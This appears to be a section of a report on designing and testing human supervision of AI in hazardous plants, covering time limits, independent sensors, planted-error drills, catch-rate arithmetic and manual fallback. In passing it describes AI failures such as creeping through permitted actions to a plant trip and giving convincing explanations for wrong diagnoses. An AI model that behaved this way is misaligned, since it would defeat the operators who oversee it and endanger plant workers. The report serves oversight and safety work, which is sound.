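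Supervision is sometimes impossible because there is too little time. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, note that people can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. That is twice as long as the operator of HSE's tank has between the alarm and the trip. A provider could give that operator a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and the petrol might still reach the trip before the operator could act correctly. Johnsen and Park prefer the term "meaningful human control" because it directs attention to the design of the whole operation, including staffing and workload. They acknowledge that this term would also need a precise definition.

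Critics also point out that the duties have no measurable standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether supervision works. Tank 912, for example, would have done well on a checklist because it had three alarms, an independent switch, staff on duty and a red stop button. But nobody had connected the button, and only testing it would have revealed that.

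Article 15 of the Act requires the provider to declare the AI's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 14 does not require a figure for the share of the AI's errors that a supervisor catches. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. A regulator could argue that this testing must cover the arrangements for supervision, though the provider would still choose the threshold.

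Flexible duties make sense because the Act covers systems as different as software that grades exams and software that shuts down a pressure vessel, and no single error rate would suit both. Even within one plant, an operator may have hours to correct a temperature but seconds to respond to a gas leak. A fixed figure could also encourage companies to train people just to pass the test, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. Major-hazard law has relied on broad duties for decades, and it requires companies to justify their choices to inspectors who know the industry.

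This is a reason not to set a universal number, but regulators could still require measurement. IEC 61511 lets each company work out how much risk reduction its own plant needs, then requires evidence that the safety system provides it. Regulators could likewise require any company that relies on people to supervise an AI to state what share of the AI's errors it expects them to catch, and to give evidence for that figure. Many companies would struggle to produce that evidence, because it takes many drills to support even a modest claim about how reliably people respond to an ordinary alarm, and an AI's mistakes are harder to simulate.

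## How can a plant design and test human supervision of AI?

A company can test how well its operators supervise an AI by planting errors and measuring the share they catch. The operators will do poorly unless they have time to act, information that does not depend on the AI, the skill to run the process, the authority to overrule the AI, and enough attention to spare for supervising it.

Gaube and colleagues break the task down similarly. The right information must be available, and the operator must notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act on it, and have an action that would work. All five conditions must hold, so a better display helps little if the operator has no time to use it. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the operator would catch only 77% of the errors.

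| What the operator needs | Design measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Limits on the AI's actions, and a safe default when nobody responds | Slower operation and some unnecessary stoppages |
| Independent information | A separate sensor | Purchase, calibration and testing |
| Competence | Regular manual operation and simulator practice | Some of the AI's savings |
| Authority | Written permission to switch the AI off without asking | Some needless switch-offs |
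| Attention | Fewer and clearer alarms, and enough staff | Engineering time and salaries |

The evidence for these measures is uneven. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI either is conceptual or relies on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The accidents at Buncefield, Texas City and Toledo provide better evidence about sensors and staffing than experiments do.

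### Time and independent information

A second gauge that worked on a different principle would have kept rising after the first gauge on Tank 912 stuck. Two identical gauges offer less protection, because at Texas City both would have misled the crew if they had shared the same outdated density setting. The operator also has to see the second reading itself. If the screen shows only an AI's estimate that combines the two readings, the operator cannot use either one to check the AI. The company must also decide in advance what to do when the gauges disagree. Stopping the transfer is safe, but it will sometimes delay a delivery because of a faulty gauge.

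Limits on what the AI may do can give the operator more time. They should be built into the basic process control system, where a fault in the AI cannot remove them. If the control system halved the flow into HSE's example tank from 1,200 to 600 cubic metres an hour near the end of a delivery, the operator would have ten minutes between the alarm and the trip instead of five. Doing this for the last 500 cubic metres would add 25 minutes to each delivery. As well as limiting each change, the control system should limit the total change over a longer period, such as an hour, because GLM-5.2 twice tripped a simulated plant through a series of permitted actions.

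The default action when an operator doesn't respond should depend on what the AI proposes. If it proposes a higher filling rate, the rate should stay the same unless the operator approves the change. If it proposes closing the inlet, the inlet should close unless the operator objects within, for example, two minutes of the alarm, which leaves three minutes before the trip. Engineers have to choose the default for each unit, because closing a valve in one place can raise the pressure in another. Unnecessary stoppages also add risk, because the plant then has to restart.

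### Fewer alarms and better displays

Johnsen and Park note that the alarm guide EEMUA 191 assumes an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour. Many control rooms have poor alarm systems. When Norway's offshore regulator audited alarms in 2021 and 2022, it criticized every installation but one. An AI that asks for approval every 15 minutes adds four interruptions an hour. These requests may be less urgent than alarms, but they also take up the operator's attention, so a company should fix its alarm system before adding an AI.

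AI could also rearrange the operator's screen to suit the situation. For her master's thesis, *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight oil and gas operators, and she recommends keeping such changes limited and predictable. Six designers assessed her recommendations in a workshop, so the thesis does not show how operators would perform with such a screen. The advice is still sensible, because an operator in a hurry looks for a reading in its usual place.

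*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people found errors made by AI agents, which carry out computer tasks in several steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Explanations and forced second looks

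Explanations also do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people two to four percentage points more likely to rely on an AI appropriately. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is not a significant difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking the AI's answer easier than working it out. An explanation that pointed to a separate gauge would meet that condition.

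A company can also make operators think about the AI's answer before accepting it, for instance by having them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs online with 199 people, who had to choose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time.

| | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with a forced second look |
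|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

The forced second look more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong and did not reduce overall accuracy. But people did much better on those questions without AI. Participants also found the forced designs more complex than plain explanations.

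The benefit may not carry over to expert work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. For slow decisions, such as choosing a new set value, a plant could reasonably try requiring the operator to read the separate gauge before the recommendation appears. When a trip is five minutes away, the delay would probably do more harm than good.

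### Skill, authority and staffing

The regular manual control that Bainbridge recommended need not cost much. Suppose that each of five shift teams runs a distillation tower by hand for two hours a month. The AI is then off for 10 of about 730 hours, and the company loses about 1.4% of the savings from using it. Operators should run the tower by hand when the process is steady and practise abnormal situations on a simulator. Existing studies don't establish how many hours are enough, so the plant has to judge from the results of its own drills.

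A written rule should let any operator switch off the AI without telephoning for permission, as the operators at Yokkaichi did, and explain afterwards. Managers should not blame anyone for switching it off needlessly. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly. For example, a bonus for saving steam would penalise operators each time they turned off an AI that saves steam.

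Staffing is the most expensive measure. One extra post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. The expense is easiest to justify for demanding work such as the start-up at Texas City. Companies can also schedule work to suit their existing staff. Johnsen and Park point out that the disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Bhopal all happened at night, and they recommend keeping safety-critical work away from night shifts and handovers. Updates to the AI would be easy to move away from those times.

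A second person watching the same screen adds less protection than a plant might expect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in laboratory searches for rare targets, two people tend to miss the same ones. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI used in hiring and found that naming two overseers risked leaving neither clearly responsible. A second operator is more useful with a separate task, such as comparing inflow with outflow.

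### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose that an AI makes 2,000 decisions a year and one in 1,000 is dangerous, which means that it would cause an accident if neither the operator nor the trip stopped it. If the operator catches 90% of the dangerous decisions, then

Decisions that reach the trip = 2,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.2 per year

If 0.2 dangerous decisions a year reach the trip and it fails one time in 100, 0.002 a year get past it, or one in 500 years. If the operator catches 60% of dangerous decisions, 0.8 a year reach the trip and 0.008 get past it, or one in 125 years. With no operator, 2 a year reach the trip and 0.02 get past it, or one in 50 years.

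This assumes that the AI, the operator and the trip fail independently. Suppose instead that a quarter of the dangerous decisions happen because a level sensor is wrong, and the operator sees only that sensor's reading. The operator then catches none of those 0.5 decisions a year, and 90% or 60% of the other 1.5.

| What relies on the faulty sensor | Operator's catch rate for other errors | Reach the trip, per year | Get past the trip, per year |
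|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 90% | 0.2 | 0.002 (one in 500 years) |
| Only the AI | 60% | 0.8 | 0.008 (one in 125 years) |
| The AI and the operator | 90% | 0.65 | 0.0065 (one in about 150 years) |
| The AI and the operator | 60% | 1.1 | 0.011 (one in about 90 years) |
| The AI, the operator and the trip | 90% | 0.65 | 0.50 (one in two years) |
| The AI, the operator and the trip | 60% | 1.1 | 0.51 (one in two years) |

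If the better operator relies on the same sensor as the AI, their real catch rate falls from 90% to about 68%. If the trip also uses that sensor, accidents become about 250 times as frequent, and better training makes almost no difference.

The number of decisions matters as much as the catch rate. An AI that made a decision every 15 minutes would make about 35,000 a year. With the same error rate and an operator who caught 90% of the dangerous decisions, 3.5 a year would still reach the trip.

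### Planting errors

Airports have planted fake threats for years, because real bombs are too rare to reveal whether security staff would notice one. Software adds an X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

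A plant can do the same in a simulator. The planted errors should include the ways in which the AI is most likely to mislead an operator:

- it relies on a stuck gauge while a separate gauge shows the true level;
- it acts on the neighbouring tank;
- it stays silent about a real fault;
- it gives a convincing explanation for a wrong diagnosis;
- it makes a series of acceptable changes that together bring the plant close to a limit.

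Each planted error must leave evidence that an operator could find in time. If it doesn't, a miss usefully reveals a fault in the design but can't be used to judge the operator. The errors must also look real. Screeners who rated a sample of the airport's images judged 34% to be unrealistic, for example because nobody would hide a gun where the software had put it. People who learn to recognise planted errors may start looking for signs of a test instead of real danger.

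A test in which the AI errs in every other decision would overstate how well operators catch its errors, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe cite a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) adds that combining several people's answers does not average out the effect, because they are all biased in the same direction.

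But testing at a realistic error rate takes too long. At one planted error per 1,000 decisions and one decision a minute, an operator would need 483 hours to encounter 29 errors. At one in 100, it would take 48 hours, or about five hours for each of ten operators. A company could run some sessions at one in ten and others at one in 100. If operators catch a smaller share of the errors at one in 100, the company should expect them to catch a still smaller share in the plant, where errors are rarer.

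Participants in the tests should be the operators who will supervise the AI, including recent recruits and holiday cover, and should come from every shift. Engineers who built the AI should not take their place, because they know its weaknesses too well. Participants should know that the company plants errors, but not when, and they should deal with their usual alarms, telephone calls and paperwork during the test. Some sessions should take place at night.

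A test should count an error as caught only if the operator stops or reverses the dangerous action before the plant reaches the trip. Voicing a doubt and then accepting the action is a miss. The operator's confidence should not count. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A plant should record which readings operators opened, because those who never looked need a different remedy from those who misunderstood what they saw.

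### Counting false interventions

An operator who rejects everything catches every error, so the test must also count how often operators stop safe decisions. Psychologists use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for how well a person can tell the two apart:

d′ = z(share of dangerous decisions stopped) − z(share of safe decisions stopped)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The table compares two operators who supervise the AI that makes 2,000 decisions a year.

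| | Trusting operator | Suspicious operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops dangerous decisions | 60% | 90% |
| Stops safe decisions | 1% | 10% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Dangerous decisions that reach the trip, per year | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Needless interventions, per year | 20 | 200 |

The suspicious operator intervenes more readily than the trusting one but is no better at telling dangerous decisions from safe ones. Each year, the suspicious operator stops 0.6 more dangerous decisions before they reach the trip, but also makes 180 more needless interventions. If more than about one in 300 needless interventions causes an upset that needs the trip, the trusting operator is safer. Training should therefore aim to improve operators' ability to tell dangerous decisions from safe ones (d′). A higher catch rate alone does not prove that d′ has risen.

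Planting more errors has a similar effect. In a laboratory version of breast screening, Chen and Howe raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% by adding planted ones. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their d′ was about the same as under the usual system of two readers. Earlier studies of cytologists and baggage screeners found that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved d′, but the effect wears off within a few dozen trials. A yearly simulator session is therefore useful as a test, but it will not keep operators alert for the rest of the year.

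### How many trials are enough

If operators catch 29 planted errors in a row, the company can be 95% confident that their catch rate is at least 90%, by the zero-failure calculation used for the alarm drills. The same confidence in a rate of at least 99% requires 299 catches in a row. If each of ten operators faced one planted error a month, 29 trials would take about three months and 299 would take two and a half years.

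A clean record is a demanding standard, because operators who catch 95% of errors have only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. The company can instead decide beforehand to run 46 trials and allow one miss, which supports the same claim of at least 90%. It must not keep testing until operators catch 29 in a row.

The result also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. If a company spreads 29 trials over five kinds of error, each kind gets about six, and six catches in a row are compatible with missing up to 39% of errors of that kind. A company that relies on operators to notice a stuck gauge needs 29 trials with a stuck gauge. Even then, the result comes from alert people in a simulator, so it is best to treat it as an upper limit on the share of errors they catch at work.

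*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that tests of human oversight need specialists and that it is unclear how often to repeat them. It suggests starting with a checklist and testing where the checklist leaves doubt. For a hazardous plant, it makes more sense to use the checklist to decide whether a test is worth running. For example, if the checklist shows that the operator has no separate reading, the company already knows that the operator will miss a stuck gauge and does not need a test to find out. A change to the AI's model, the display or the staffing is a good reason to repeat the test.

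### Returning to manual control

Before a company installs the AI, it should measure how well its operators run the unit by hand. Without that baseline, it cannot tell later whether they have lost skill.

The drill begins in the simulator, where an instructor, without warning, switches off the AI and everything that depends on it, such as explained alarms and predicted levels. The operators have to bring the unit to a steady state inside its limits and keep it there. Timing stops only when the unit has stayed steady for a set period, perhaps half an hour. If the unit would drift from normal running to a dangerous limit in 40 minutes, a cautious target is to have it under control within 20.

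Some drills with the AI switched off should start in the middle of a process upset, since that is when the AI is most likely to fail or operators are most likely to distrust it. Others should last a whole shift and include a handover, because a crew may manage for an hour on what it remembers from before the AI was switched off.

The company then repeats the drill on the real unit in steady conditions, with an experienced supervisor present and every trip in service. Unlike a simulator, this drill can show whether the real switch works (the stop button at Buncefield did not), whether valves hold their positions when the AI stops controlling them, and whether the conventional controllers take over smoothly. After a real failure, the AI should return in an advisory role first, so that operators can compare its choices with their own before it moves valves again.

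### Signs that supervision is weakening

Between tests, a company can watch for changes in daily work. Most of them have an innocent explanation as well.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Operators accept almost everything | The AI has improved | See whether they still catch planted errors |
| They decide faster | They have more experience | See whether they still open the separate reading |
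| Nobody has switched the AI off for months | Nobody had a reason to | Run an unannounced manual drill |
| Operators ask before switching it off | They like to keep colleagues informed | Ask what they would do if nobody answered |
| The trip operates more often after the AI acts | The feed has become more variable | Investigate every case |
| New operators have never run the unit by hand | None | Check the training records |

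If operators normally reject 20 of the AI's decisions a year, a month without a rejection will happen by chance about one time in five, so it is little evidence of a problem. Three months without one would happen by chance less than one time in 100 and deserves investigation.

Someone other than the operator has to look at these figures. Uber had recordings of its safety driver, but its managers rarely looked at them. Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate level of oversight, in which people study the AI's performance over weeks and can have it retrained or withdrawn. Those people should also review how well the supervision is working. If they use the figures to punish individuals, operators will soon learn to open the separate reading without looking at it.

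### When to replace the human check

An automatic check is the better choice when the operator cannot detect, decide and act within the time available, or when engineers can write the check as a rule, such as comparing two gauges or comparing inflow with outflow. A simple program can make these comparisons every second, without the lapses in attention that affect people. The program has to be independent of the AI and should not rely on the same sensor as the AI.

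The company should also replace the human check if tests show that, even after design improvements, operators cannot reach the catch rate that the risk assessment assumes. A human check can sometimes make decisions worse. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes a growing body of research in which people and AI together often perform worse than the AI alone. This is most likely when the AI is very reliable and people overrule it needlessly. The AI still needs some check, since even a rare error can be disastrous in a hazardous plant.

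An automatic check catches only the errors that its designers foresaw, so the best arrangement often combines one with a human operator. Suppose that a check covers four out of five of the AI's dangerous decisions and misses one in 100 of those. If an operator independently catches 60% of the dangerous decisions that the check lets through, about 0.17 a year would reach the trip. That is slightly better than the 0.2 a year from an operator who catches 90% with no automatic check, and it is probably easier to achieve.

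Where the automatic check takes over completely, the operator should still be able to stop the AI. The risk assessment should assume that the operator never does, and the plant must be safe enough on that assumption.
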